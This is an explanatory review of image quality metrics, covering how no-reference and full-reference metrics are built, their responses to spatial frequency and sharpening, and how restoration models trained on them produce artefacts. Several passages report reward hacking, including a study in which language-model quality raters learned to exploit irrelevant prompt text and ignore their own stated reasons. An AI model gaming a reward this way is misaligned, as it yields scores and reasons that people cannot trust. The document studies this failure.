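BRISQUE uses the same kind of features as NIQE but learns from human ratings how to turn them into a score. Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik computed its 36 features for images in the LIVE collection, which contains 779 damaged versions of 29 photographs. They used support vector regression, a method for fitting a smooth function to examples, to predict each image's rating from its features. On LIVE images not used in the fitting, the median Spearman correlation between predictions and ratings was 0.94. SSIM reached 0.91, even though it compares each image with the original.

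The LIVE image quality database has only five types of distortion. Zhang, Zhang and Bovik warn that when a metric fitted to some distortions is applied to a different one, its prediction will be "unpredictable and likely inaccurate". When they fitted BRISQUE and similar metrics to one database and tested them on others, NIQE and IL-NIQE clearly did better.

Newer metrics learn the features as well. *MUSIQ* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a network that accepts images of any size. It keeps a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels at full size and adds two smaller copies with the same proportions, whose longer sides measure 384 and 224 pixels. The full-size version preserves fine detail, while the copies make the overall composition easier to capture. MUSIQ cuts all three into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, padding the edges where necessary. The photograph yields 300 patches, and the copies yield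 108 and 42.

Each patch holds 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels. A small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the patch, compresses them to a vector of 384 numbers. MUSIQ adds one learned vector for the patch's position on a ten-by-ten grid and another for its scale. Patches that cover the same part of the scene at different scales therefore get similar position vectors.

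MUSIQ then places one extra vector, which belongs to no patch, in front of the other 450. All 451 pass through a transformer, the type of network behind language models. In each of its 14 layers, every vector absorbs a weighted mixture of information from all the others. The effect of a blurred patch can thus depend on what surrounds it. After the last layer, MUSIQ uses only the extra vector, z, to compute the score:

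$$\hat q = w^{\top}z+b$$

Ke and colleagues first trained the network to recognise objects, then adjusted its parameters, along with w and b, to reduce the average difference between the score and the mean opinion score. They gave MUSIQ no definition of blur, noise or good composition. Whatever MUSIQ measures is encoded in its 27 million parameters, and the ratings were the only evidence of quality used to set them.

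Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *MANIQA*, had a harder kind of image in mind. Restoration models based on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train against a second network that separates their outputs from real photographs, add realistic texture that was never in the scene. Older metrics did poorly on such images. MANIQA takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels and computes both a score s and a weight ω for each patch of 8 by 8 pixels:

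$$\hat q=\frac{\sum_i \omega_i s_i}{\sum_i \omega_i}$$

For testing, the team averaged the result over 20 random crops. The weights let important regions count for more, but they also create a second way to get a high score. For example, two patches with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.78. Shifting the weights to 0.95 and 0.05 raises the result to 0.87, although neither patch has improved.

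### Phrases and grades

CLIP is a network trained on about 400 million pairs of images and captions to give each image a vector similar to that of its caption. CLIP-IQA turns it into a quality metric without training on ratings. Gao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Guided Debiasing for No-Reference Enhancement Image Quality Assessment*, call the method prompt pairing. It compares the image with two opposite phrases, "Good photo" and "Bad photo":

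$$q=\frac{e^{\tau s_{\text{good}}}}{e^{\tau s_{\text{good}}}+e^{\tau s_{\text{bad}}}}$$

Each s is the similarity between the image's vector and one phrase's vector, and τ is a scale factor, 100 in the released CLIP models. Similarities of 0.22 and 0.20 give a score of 0.88, and equal similarities give 0.5. A small change in CLIP's representation of the image can therefore change the score a lot. A later version, CLIP-IQA+, replaces the fixed phrases with ones learned from ratings.

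LIQE also starts from CLIP and trains on ratings. It compares the image with many sentences, each naming a type of scene, a type of distortion and one of five quality grades. It then converts the similarities to probabilities and adds them up for each grade. The score is the average grade, from 1 to 5, weighted by these totals.

Q-Align and DeQA use a language model with 7 billion parameters. Q-Align's training converts each mean opinion score into one of the words "bad", "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent", and teaches the model to answer with that word. To score a new image, Q-Align averages the numbers from 1 for "bad" to 5 for "excellent", weighting each by the probability that its word comes next in the model's answer. If "excellent" has a probability of 0.1, "good" 0.6 and "fair" 0.3, the score is 3.8.

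Converting a rating into a single word discards information. If the scale from 1 to 5 is divided into five equal bands, images rated 3.5 and 4.1 are both labelled "good". DeQA is instead trained to reproduce a probability distribution over the words, based on the mean rating and how much viewers disagreed.

Several newer metrics have a language model write its reasons before giving a score, and use reinforcement learning to bring the score closer to human ratings. *Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reasons affect the score by replacing them with text the model had written about a different image. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this lowered the Spearman correlation from 0.60 to 0.05 before reinforcement learning, but only from 0.93 to 0.92 after one form of it. A larger model still depended heavily on its text after training. A sensible explanation is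 therefore weak evidence that the score is sound. The team also found that the models learned to exploit irrelevant text in the prompt when it correlated with the ratings, so a quality metric can itself be a product of reward hacking.

### No target image

A no-reference metric has no original image whose exact copy would get the best score. NIQE's distance is zero for every image whose average features match those of the good photographs, and these 36 averages specify almost nothing about a picture. Cutting a photograph into 96-pixel blocks and shuffling them would change its features only near the seams, so its NIQE score would barely change.

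MUSIQ and Q-Align would probably penalise such a jumble because they combine information from the whole image. But neither metric uses the restoration model's input, so a model that always returned the same flawless landscape would get excellent scores.

Smaller errors of this kind occur in practice. The supplement to *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors* (2025) includes a picture of text on a sign. The original has a MUSIQ score of 48.9, while a super-resolution model's sharper version, with mangled characters, scored 75.2. The developers had fine-tuned this model to raise its MUSIQ score, but a version without that fine-tuning made similar mistakes and also scored higher than the original, at 61.0. Someone reading the sign might prefer blurred letters to wrong ones. MUSIQ cannot make this distinction because its input does not show what the letters should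 be.

If an original image exists, a developer can restore some of the constraint that a no-reference metric lacks by adding a full-reference loss. Otherwise, the main limits on how the model can change the picture are its starting point and any penalty for moving away from that point.

### The range of the ratings

The trained metrics are also less accurate on images that are less like the rated ones they learned from. In *MR-IQA-2*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared metrics trained on KonIQ-10k, a collection of ordinary photographs. MUSIQ's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.93 on other photographs from KonIQ-10k, 0.56 on KADID-10k, whose images have artificial damage, and 0.63 on a collection of AI-generated images. DeQA's correlations on the same three sets were 0.94, 0.69 and 0.73.

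When Yang and colleagues trained MANIQA on part of KADID, its correlation on the rest was 0.94. In the comparison by Li, Lin and colleagues, which trained MANIQA on KonIQ, the correlation on KADID was 0.47. The network was essentially the same, so the gap is due to the choice of training images and not to KADID being unusually difficult.

Gao and colleagues argue that metrics for enhanced photographs often associate the visual style of particular enhancement programs with quality. This is a problem when such a metric is used as a reward, because a model's style keeps changing during training.

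The main rating collections are also small and fairly old.

| Collection | Year | Rated images | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | 2006 | 779 | Artificial damage of 5 kinds |
| CSIQ | 2010 | 866 | Artificial damage of 6 kinds |
| AVA | 2012 | 250,000 | Photographs rated for aesthetic appeal |
| TID2013 | 2013 | 3,000 | Artificial damage of 24 kinds |
| KADID-10k | 2019 | 10,125 | Artificial damage of 25 kinds |
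| KonIQ-10k | 2020 | About 10,000 | Ordinary photographs |
| SPAQ | 2020 | 11,125 | Photographs from 66 smartphones |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 2020 | 40,000, plus 120,000 crops | Ordinary photographs |
| PIPAL | 2020 | 29,000 | 250 photographs, each in 116 altered versions |

Some of these collections are less varied than their image counts suggest. PIPAL has more than 1.13 million human judgments, but they cover versions of only 250 scenes. It is the only collection in the table built around the outputs of restoration models, but it predates the diffusion models that now dominate the field. AVA is by far the largest, but its viewers rated beauty, which depends on subject and composition as well as technical quality.

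Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered*, compare these figures with those of two large restoration models, SUPIR and HYPIR. Both were trained on about 20 million high-quality images, or 2,000 for every photograph in KonIQ. HYPIR has 12 billion parameters, more than 400 times as many as MUSIQ, and trains on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Q-Align and DeQA work at 448 by 448, so an image of that size must be reduced to less than half its width before they can score it.

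Yu and colleagues suggest that this gap may be one reason why metrics judge generated detail poorly. The lack of relevant ratings is probably a bigger problem than the number of parameters. DeQA is as large as many image generators, yet its correlation drops sharply outside its training collection, and it missed the duplicated limbs in Hong and colleagues' test. Judging an image may well require a smaller network than generating one, but a metric has no basis for judging defects that are absent from both its ratings and its earlier training.

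### Why developers use these metrics anyway

No-reference metrics are often the only option. A damaged family photograph has no clean original, nor does a picture that a model generates from a text prompt. Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik noted that when images are sent over networks, the original is rarely available where the quality score is needed. No-reference metrics can also reward an improvement on a mediocre original, which most full-reference metrics penalise.

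The recent metrics also track progress in restoration more closely than the usual full-reference ones. Yu and colleagues scored the outputs of many restoration methods for 100 images. As methods moved from minimising pixel error to GANs and then to diffusion models, PSNR and SSIM fell, and LPIPS rated GAN outputs above diffusion outputs that looked better. MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA rose at each step, in line with human judgment. Part of this agreement may be accidental, because these metrics tend to give higher scores to fine detail and newer methods produce more of it.

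The supplement to *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors* reports a more direct test of 20 no-reference metrics in 42 variants, which differ mainly in their training data. It measured how often each metric's ranking matched the human choice on 1,212 pairs of super-resolution results from SBS180K, a collection of human choices between two images. The table shows the default variant of selected metrics.

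| Metric | Agreement with human choices (%) |
|---|---|
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 76.4 |
| NIMA | 74.9 |
| MUSIQ | 74.5 |
| LIQE | 74.0 |
| Q-Align | 73.8 |
| TOPIQ | 73.1 |
| HyperIQA | 72.3 |
| MANIQA | 70.5 |
| CLIP-IQA+ | 70.3 |
| CLIP-IQA | 68.4 |
| IL-NIQE | 57.9 |
| NIQE | 56.4 |
| BRISQUE | 55.1 |
| PIQE | 46.2 |

NIQE and BRISQUE are of little use for choosing between super-resolution results, since guessing would give 50%. The recent metrics are far better, but even the best failed to match people's choices on almost one pair in four. Some of these mismatches must reflect disagreement among the people. With 1,212 pairs, a result near 75% has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the order at the top of the table is uncertain. Q-Align, with 7 billion parameters, did not visibly outperform MUSIQ, which has 27 million.

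The supplement concludes that training data affect accuracy, and the variants support this. TOPIQ scored 73.1% when trained on KonIQ but 58.2% when trained on FLIVE, another name for the PaQ-2-PiQ collection. MUSIQ dropped to 66.4% when trained on the aesthetic ratings in AVA. But there is no simple rule for choosing a collection. The top-scoring metric, also called PaQ-2-PiQ, was trained on the same collection as the weaker TOPIQ variant. MANIQA trained on PIPAL, the collection closest to the task, scored 69.6%, slightly less than its default variant. Scores also varied with the software implementation, and a second implementation of BRISQUE scored 61.0%.

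Average agreement can also hide errors at the top of the ranking, where a reward has most influence. The same supplement examined MUSIQ on HGGT, a collection in which people marked enhanced versions of photographs as better or worse than the original. About 6% of the groups of images contained a version marked as worse, and MUSIQ gave such a version the highest score in roughly 34% of those groups. According to the supplement, this should do little harm because it affects only about 2% of training examples. The 2% estimate applies when MUSIQ selects among finished images, but a model that trains directly on the score can learn to produce more of the images that MUSIQ overrates.

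## How metrics respond to different spatial frequencies

A model can change an image at any spatial frequency, and the metric it trains on determines which changes raise its score. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai et al., 2026) compared how 34 full-reference metrics and human vision respond to different spatial frequencies. Its method doesn't work for no-reference metrics. The evidence about those comes mostly from sharpening images and measuring how their scores change.

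### What people see

To measure contrast sensitivity, experimenters show a viewer a grating, which is a pattern of regular stripes, and have the viewer adjust its contrast until the stripes are only just visible. Contrast here is the difference between the lightest and darkest luminance divided by their sum. *Edge-Aware Image Color Appearance and Difference Modeling* defines the contrast sensitivity function as the inverse of this threshold:

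$$\text{CSF}(f)=\frac{1}{\text{thresh}(f)}$$

If stripes that vary between 99.5 and 100.5 units of luminance are just visible, the contrast threshold is 0.005 and the sensitivity is 200. The sensitivity curve also depends on the brightness and size of the pattern, which may be why published peaks differ. Hammou and colleagues put the peak between 2 and 4 cycles per degree, while *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (Tariq, Tursun and colleagues, 2018) puts it between 6 and 8.

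This function describes faint patterns on a plain background. Photographs are rarely plain, and their texture tends to hide distortions, an effect called contrast masking. Grain that stands out in a clear sky can disappear in gravel. At very low contrast, the effect can reverse. Faint stripes already in the background make new stripes easier to detect if the two line up, but random background noise does not.

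In 1975, the vision scientists Georgeson and Sullivan asked viewers to adjust the contrast of gratings between 0.25 and 25 cycles per degree until each looked as strong as a reference grating at 5 cycles per degree. Very coarse and very fine gratings needed much more contrast than the reference when it was faint, but all frequencies needed about the same contrast when it was strong. This effect is called contrast constancy. The contrast sensitivity function is therefore a poor guide to how bad a clearly visible artefact looks, and a metric that filters every error through that function will underrate a high-contrast, fine-grained pattern.

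### Pixel error treats all frequencies alike

Suppose a model's output differs from the reference by a grating of amplitude A, so that the error swings between +A and −A. Over whole cycles, the square of a sine wave averages one half, so

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}A^2\sin^2(2\pi f i+\varphi)=\frac{A^2}{2}$$

The MSE of a grating does not depend on its frequency f, except at exactly 0.5 cycles per pixel, where it depends on where the pixels fall on the wave. A grating with an amplitude of 20.5 levels has an MSE of 210, like the altered boat photographs, whether its stripes are broad or fine. Any other error is a sum of gratings, and its MSE is the sum of their MSEs, all with the same weight.

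Mean squared error weights all spatial frequencies equally, but in practice it still favours coarse structure, because fine texture in photographs is usually weak. Erasing a sinusoidal texture with an amplitude of 4 levels adds 8 to the error, while brightening the whole picture by 3 levels, which few viewers would notice, adds 9.

### Tests of 34 full-reference metrics

Hammou and colleagues ran vision experiments with metrics in place of human viewers. In the detection test, the reference was a plain grey image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and the test image added a Gabor patch, a small grating that fades out towards its edges. They varied the patch's frequency and contrast and assumed about 60 pixels per degree of visual angle, which matches the ITU's design viewing distance. They used floating-point or 16-bit images because rounding to 8 bits would erase very faint stripes.

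A model of human vision called castleCSF supplied the threshold for each pattern. The metric's output was then computed at several multiples of that threshold. A metric that follows human sensitivity gives the same score to all patterns at twice their threshold, whatever their frequency, and a worse score to all patterns at four times their threshold. The alignment score is the correlation between the metric's outputs and the multiples, so 1 is ideal.

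In the masking test, the reference image already contained a grating or random noise, and the test image was the same with a Gabor patch added. The contrast matching test measured the contrast at which a grating got the same score as a reference grating at 5 cycles per degree, and how far that contrast was from Georgeson and Sullivan's human data.

| Metric | Detection (higher is better) | Masking by stripes (higher is better) | Masking by noise (higher is better) | Matching error (lower is better) |
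|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.428 | 0.446 | 0.469 | 0.330 |
| SSIM | 0.062 | 0.483 | 0.569 | 0.507 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.682 | 0.559 | 0.535 | 0.230 |
| NLPD | 0.484 | 0.531 | 0.487 | 0.279 |
| FLIP | 0.718 | 0.449 | 0.477 | 0.311 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.393 | 0.879 | 0.839 | 0.408 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 0.291 | 0.616 | 0.903 | 0.562 |
| DISTS | 0.324 | 0.561 | 0.798 | 0.454 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.890 | 0.701 | 0.570 | 0.333 |

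PSNR gets 0.428 for detection although it ignores frequency, because stronger patterns still produce larger errors. SSIM does far worse because it is most sensitive to the finest patterns. Its standard window is 11 pixels wide and gives most weight to the centre, so coarse stripes barely vary within it and hardly affect the contrast term. On a mid-grey background, stripes with an amplitude of 5 levels lower SSIM to about 0.82 at 15 cycles per degree, where a cycle is four pixels wide, but only to about 0.94 at 4 cycles per degree, close to the peak of human sensitivity. MS-SSIM largely corrects this, because coarse stripes fit inside the window on its smaller copies of the image.

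ColorVideoVDP, a metric from the Cambridge group, has the best detection score of the 34 metrics. It is built on castleCSF, the model that also supplied the correct answers, so the result mainly confirms that the metric works as designed. Two versions with an added neural network give more informative results. They scored 0.671 and 0.259, so learning to predict ratings evidently does not preserve a realistic response to simple patterns.

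LPIPS and DISTS did poorly on detection but very well on masking, especially masking by noise. Neither was trained on masking data, so the behaviour must come from the recognition networks inside them. This is useful for training because an LPIPS loss penalises a model less for errors hidden in busy texture, where people would also overlook them. PSNR, SSIM and FLIP showed hardly any masking.

Human sensitivity varies with spatial frequency at low contrast but becomes constant at high contrast, and no metric reproduced this change. PSNR responds equally to all frequencies at every contrast, which is right only for high-contrast patterns. Metrics that apply a contrast sensitivity function, such as FLIP and ColorVideoVDP, keep nearly the same uneven response as contrast increases. As a result, PSNR and ColorVideoVDP have almost the same matching error. Artefacts that spoil a picture are usually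 well above the threshold of visibility, so contrast matching is probably a more informative test of a training loss than contrast detection.

### Conflicting results for LPIPS and DISTS

Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues (2023), in *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics*, also tested metrics with Gabor patches on plain grey. They too found that MS-SSIM is most sensitive at intermediate frequencies, as people are. But they found that LPIPS's sensitivity peaks at high frequencies, "the opposite of humans", and that DISTS's is nearly flat. In the Cambridge and Netflix tests, the sensitivity of both metrics peaked clearly at intermediate frequencies, though not at the same frequency as human sensitivity.

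Part of the difference probably comes from the contrast of the patterns. Hepburn and colleagues used ordinary 8-bit images, so they could not go below a contrast of 0.05. They compared the metrics' curves at that contrast with human sensitivity at the detection threshold, which is below 0.005, so their faintest pattern had at least ten times the contrast that people can just detect. LPIPS passes an image through several nonlinear layers and rescales the results, so its curve may have a different shape at high contrast than at low contrast.

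Hepburn and colleagues tested frequencies only up to 12 cycles per degree, so if a metric's sensitivity peaks near that limit and then falls, their test shows only the rise. The peak's position in cycles per degree also depends on the assumed screen, because LPIPS and DISTS receive only pixels. A peak at 0.2 cycles per pixel lies at 12 cycles per degree on a screen with 60 pixels per degree, but at 6.4 on one with 32. DISTS can also miss high frequencies if large images are shrunk first, as in the DISTS paper. Shrinking a picture from 1,080 to 256 pixels in height removes everything above about 7 cycles per degree at 60 pixels per degree.

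The two teams also calculated sensitivity differently. Hepburn and colleagues divided the metric's distance by the plain pixel distance:

$$S(x,y)=\frac{D(x,y)}{\lVert x-y\rVert_2}$$

Dividing by pixel distance cannot explain the disagreement over peaks. Gratings of equal contrast have nearly the same pixel distance at every frequency, so the division rescales the whole curve without moving its peak. The division does, however, affect comparisons between weak and strong patterns.

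Findings also conflict for NLPD, a metric that splits the image into frequency bands and divides each by its local strength. Hepburn and colleagues found that its sensitivity curve flattened as contrast rose, as human sensitivity does, but Hammou and colleagues found little flattening in their matching test. That test covered a much wider range, from 0.25 to 25 cycles per degree, and NLPD may resemble human vision only in the middle of it.

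The studies agree that neither LPIPS nor DISTS follows the human curve, which is the point that matters most for training. Tariq and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They fed gratings to recognition networks, including the two used in LPIPS, and measured the response of each channel, the part of a layer that produces one feature map. Some channels responded strongly to changes in frequency where human sensitivity is high, and others did not. Distances based on channels that did this well and also distinguished the orientation of stripes agreed better with human ratings than distances based on the worst channels. A metric that combines many channels therefore mixes useful frequency responses with poor ones.

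Grating tests are still uncommon in the design of new metrics. *JLD* (2026) is an exception. It plots its full-reference metric's response to brightness and colour gratings on crops of real photographs, next to human curves.

### Why no-reference metrics cannot take these tests

A detection test uses the metric to measure the distance between a striped image and a plain grey one. A no-reference metric cannot measure this distance because it scores each image separately. Neither image resembles the photographs the metric was built for, and plain grey is not an example of perfect quality. NIQE cannot score plain grey sensibly because every normalised pixel is zero, which leaves no spread of values to fit a curve to.

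If stripes were added to a photograph, the change in score would reflect preference as well as visibility, because people can see a change clearly and still like it. An unchanged score might mean that the metric did not detect the stripes or that it does not treat them as a defect.

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) avoided this problem for language models that accept images by asking them about patterns at each frequency, in 25 different wordings, and deriving sensitivity curves from the answers. Q-Align and DeQA are built on models of this general type, but a model's ability to report a pattern does not determine how much that pattern changes a quality score.

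### What sharpening does to a clean photograph

Unsharp masking, a standard sharpening filter, makes the issue concrete. *OCR accuracy improvement on document images through a novel pre-processing approach* (2015) describes the steps. The program isolates the high-frequency band by subtracting a blurred copy, then adds that band back to the original. If x is the original, B(x) is the blurred copy and a is the amount of sharpening, the result is

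$$y=x+a\,(x-B(x))$$

A blur shaped like a bell curve, with a standard deviation of s pixels, multiplies stripes of frequency f by exp(−2π²s²f²). Unsharp masking therefore multiplies them by

$$g(f)=1+a\left(1-e^{-2\pi^2s^2f^2}\right)$$

With a = 1 and s = 1 pixel, the gains are as follows.

| Cycles per pixel | Cycles per degree at 60 pixels per degree | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.05 |
| 0.25 | 15 | 1.71 |
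| 0.5 | 30 | 1.99 |

The sharpening filter raises the contrast of stripes near the peak of human sensitivity by 5% and doubles the contrast of the finest ones. At an edge between grey levels of 100 and 150, it raises the nearest bright pixel to about 165 and lowers the nearest dark one to about 85. These light and dark lines make the edge look crisper, but if they are too strong, they become visible as halos.

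Now suppose the original was already clean and serves as the reference. A grating of amplitude A becomes one of amplitude gA, so the error has amplitude (g − 1)A and an MSE of

$$\frac{(g-1)^2A^2}{2}$$

For stripes of amplitude A = 10, the mean squared error is 0.12 at 0.05 cycles per pixel and 25 at 0.25. SSIM falls to about 0.90 for the finer stripes and stays near 1 for the coarser ones. The squared error is zero only when the filter's gain g is 1. It rises when the filter weakens the stripes and also when it strengthens them, even if viewers prefer the sharpened version.

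Sharpening can improve a full-reference score if the image is softer than the reference. Suppose the reference has stripes of amplitude 10 at 0.25 cycles per pixel and a restoration model reproduces them at amplitude 5, giving an MSE of 12.5. If a sharpening filter raises the amplitude to 8.5, the MSE drops to about 1. A second pass would raise the amplitude to 14.6, well past the reference's 10, and the MSE would climb back to 10.6.

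That calculation assumes that the model put the stripes in the right place. Models often misplace detail, and the filter amplifies those mistakes too. *Sharpening the Ensemble* (2026) applied unsharp masking to brain scans in which a pair of models had filled in missing regions. No combination of blur width (s) and amount (a) improved on the unsharpened SSIM of 0.8767, and with s = 1 and a = 1 it fell to 0.8728. For a given width, the mean squared error rose steadily with the amount. Some full-reference metrics do reward sharpening, including Netflix's video metric VMAF, which has a variant designed to remove that gain.

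A no-reference metric receives only y. If sharpening raises the amplitude of a fabric's texture from 10 to 17, y contains the same information about that texture as if the camera had recorded 17. Whether the score goes up depends on how the metric relates texture to quality. In most rating collections, blurred photographs get low ratings and crisp ones get high ratings, so a metric trained on them is likely to associate fine detail with quality. The ratings provide much less evidence about where that association should end, because few of the rated images have too much detail.

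NIQE compares every image with the same average statistics of good photographs, so extreme sharpening should worsen an image's score. But a photograph of mist or soft skin may have less fine detail than that average. Sharpening can then bring it closer to the average while making it less like the scene.

### Do no-reference metrics reward sharpening?

Yu and colleagues argue that MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA partly equate high-frequency variation with quality. They show images whose scores rise after unsharp masking, and others whose scores rise when they are downscaled without anti-aliasing. Anti-aliasing blurs away detail that is too fine for the smaller image. Without it, that detail appears as false patterns, so the higher-scoring images in the second group contain false detail. For example, when an image shrinks to half its width, stripes at 0.4 cycles per pixel should become stripes at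 0.8, which is too fine for the new pixel grid. They appear instead as coarser stripes at 0.2 cycles per pixel.

In some photographs, the metrics penalize a deliberately blurred background as if it were damage. A restoration model can then raise its score by sharpening a background that a portrait photographer may want soft. In other examples, over-sharpened restorations score higher than the original photographs but look worse.

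These examples show that such errors occur, but Yu and colleagues do not count how often they occur or ask viewers to compare the same edits. *ScaleResfusion* (2026) provides similar examples, with pairs of restorations in which the one with more visible artefacts has higher MUSIQ and MANIQA scores.

In *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?*, Singh, Rajput and Vishwakarma (November 2026) increased the colour saturation of underwater photographs and applied unsharp masking, then checked how often the result outscored the enhanced version that people had rated highest. Under MUSIQ, the edited photographs outscored that version in 53%, 48% and 69% of scenes in three collections, compared with 28%, 22% and 50% for the unedited photographs, which were tested on a smaller set of scenes. Under CLIP-IQA+, the rate fell from 66%, 42% and 64% for the unedited photographs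 to 42%, 16% and 36% for the edited ones. Under Q-Align, the edited photographs scored higher in at most 27% of scenes.

Therefore, not all no-reference metrics give higher scores to photographs edited this way. However, the test cannot separate the effect of sharpening from that of saturation, and nobody asked people to compare the edited photographs with the highest-rated ones.

Singh and colleagues asked 20 people to compare edited photographs with unedited ones. Most preferred mild sharpening, so it is correct for a metric to reward a little of it. After 20 rounds of saturation, sharpening and local contrast enhancement, only 1% of votes went to the edited version. MANIQA scored this 20-round version above people's favourite enhancement in three photographs, which the team had selected to show this reversal. In one case the scores were 0.37 and 0.13. Q-Align gave the 20-round version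 about the lowest possible grade in all three.

*ATune* (2026) has the most useful comparison with human judgment. It describes a model that retouches photographs by setting the sliders of an editing program. In its study, 157 people compared ATune's edits with those of other systems on 1,837 pairs, and nine no-reference metrics scored the same pairs. Two of the other systems, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, are general-purpose AI models that set the same program's sliders, while NeurOP and AdaInt learned from expert edits. The table divides the pairs into thirds by how much sharper ATune's edit was than the competing one.

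| Competitor | Measure | Least added sharpness (%) | Middle third (%) | Most added sharpness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Human votes for ATune | 49.0 | 54.7 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Pairs where more metrics favour ATune | 39.3 | 75.0 | 76.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Human votes for ATune | 52.0 | 58.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Pairs where more metrics favour ATune | 56.0 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
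| NeurOP or AdaInt | Human votes for ATune | 39.8 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| NeurOP or AdaInt | Pairs where more metrics favour ATune | 60.3 | 86.2 | 91.8 |

From the first to the middle third, support for ATune rises by 26 to 36 percentage points in the metrics but by only 6 to 10 in the human vote. As sharpness increases further, the metrics still strongly favour ATune, while the human vote stays level or falls, though the margins of error are too wide to be sure of a decline.

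This analysis calls for caution because the team chose it after seeing the votes, sharper edits may differ in other ways, and ATune's training had used three of the nine metrics. But the other six metrics show the same tendency. Across ATune's and Claude's edits, the correlation between the difference in sharpness and the difference in the average score from these six metrics was 0.58, 0.67 and 0.28 on three sets of photographs.

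*ATune* also shows the two types of metric giving conflicting results on the same edits. On photographs that an expert had also retouched by hand, ATune's versions scored higher than the expert's on Q-Align. But LPIPS, measured against the expert's versions, was worse for ATune's versions (0.164) than for the unedited photographs (0.135), which the paper attributes to sharpening that the expert had not applied.

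The pattern also appears in video. *How Accurate are Video Quality Models for Diffusion-Based Video Super-Resolution?* (2026) compared metrics with human ratings and found that NIQE, MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA+ consistently overrated a method that oversharpens. There is also slight evidence of the pattern in training. *MDIQA* (2025) describes a metric with a separate sharpness score and uses it to train a restoration model. Giving sharpness more weight improved the model's results on other no-reference metrics.

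Noise is also high-frequency content, and MUSIQ does not reliably penalise it. Singh and colleagues had Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro copy 20 photographs 50 times in succession, telling it to change nothing. The noise grew from 1.0 to 2.6 grey levels, and the average MUSIQ score rose while the average Q-Align score fell. The colours also drifted, so noise may not fully explain the score changes.

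None of these studies changed one frequency band at a time. A controlled test would strengthen a single band in the same set of photographs by known amounts, then record each metric's scores and viewers' choices. It could show how much the band can be strengthened before each metric's scores stop matching those choices. Sharpening filters cannot show this because they alter many frequencies at once.

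Such a test would also have to control image size. In *ATune*, the typical gain in PaQ-2-PiQ's score on one set of photographs grew from 1.78 to 6.99 when the metric received full-size images instead of its usual smaller ones. Shrinking an image 1,024 pixels wide to Q-Align's input size removes frequencies above about 0.22 cycles per pixel, which unsharp masking amplifies most. A generator trained on Q-Align at this size therefore gets neither reward nor penalty for the finest detail it produces.

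## Artefacts and inflated scores under full-reference metrics

Under most full-reference metrics, no image can score better than an exact copy of the reference. But a restoration model rarely has enough information to produce that copy, and among the images it can produce, the one with the best score may look bad. In their comparison of metrics for optimisation, Ding and colleagues tested how often this happens, first by adjusting the pixels of single images and then by training restoration networks.

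### Recovering a reference image

For the first test, the team took 17 metrics, a reference image x and a starting image. A program then changed the starting image's pixels step by step to find the image with the smallest distance D from the reference:

$$y^*=\arg\min_{y} D(x,y)$$

Recovering a reference image by optimising a metric is much easier than restoration because the correct answer is available to the metric throughout. Some runs started from random noise and others from a JPEG-compressed copy of the reference. Every metric's score improved substantially, but only some runs recovered the reference. MS-SSIM, NLPD, DISTS and PAMSE, a variant of mean squared error, succeeded. Many of the others produced an image that looked worse than the starting image, often with artefacts peculiar to the metric.

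Ding and colleagues attribute these failures to lossy internal representations, which give visibly different images the same score. For example, the metric GTI-CNN uses a network designed to tolerate shifts and other geometric changes, but the network also discards much other information. Optimizing the lossy metrics recovered more of the picture when starting from the JPEG copy than from noise, because the copy already had roughly the right brightness in each region, which a metric that ignores brightness cannot restore.

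### Training 44 networks

The second test used ten of these metrics and mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the pixel differences without squaring. Some of the ten had done poorly in the recovery test. The team trained a separate network on each metric for each of four tasks, which makes 44 networks:

- removing strong random noise, with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels
- removing blur from camera or object motion, without information about that motion
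- enlarging images four times
- compressing images to at most 0.25 bits per pixel

All the networks learned from the same 4,744 photographs. Each one trained on absolute error first and then on its assigned metric, so training on the metric always started from a network that already worked reasonably well.

The team then scored all the results with all 11 metrics. In 43 of 44 cases, the network trained on a metric had the best average score on that metric. The exception was a deblurring network trained on absolute error, which came second on that metric. Poor optimisation therefore cannot explain the bad pictures that some of these networks produced.

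To find out how the pictures looked, 25 people compared results for 20 test photographs. With 55 possible pairings of the 11 metrics, there were 4,400 image pairs, and at least five people judged each. They saw the two results on either side of the reference, could zoom in, and had unlimited time to choose the better one. A Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into a quality value μ for each result, so that the probability of people preferring result i to result j is

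$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{\mu_i}}{e^{\mu_i}+e^{\mu_j}}$$

A lead of 1 in μ means that people prefer the result 73% of the time.

LPIPS and DISTS produced the best pictures in deblurring, super-resolution and compression, while MS-SSIM and absolute error did best in denoising. MS-SSIM predicts human ratings far better than absolute error, but had no statistically significant advantage over it in any task. Training on many of the other metrics gave worse pictures than training on absolute error, the simplest measure in the test. This is close to the strict definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*, because networks first trained on absolute error improved on the new metric but produced worse pictures than networks that continued training on absolute error.

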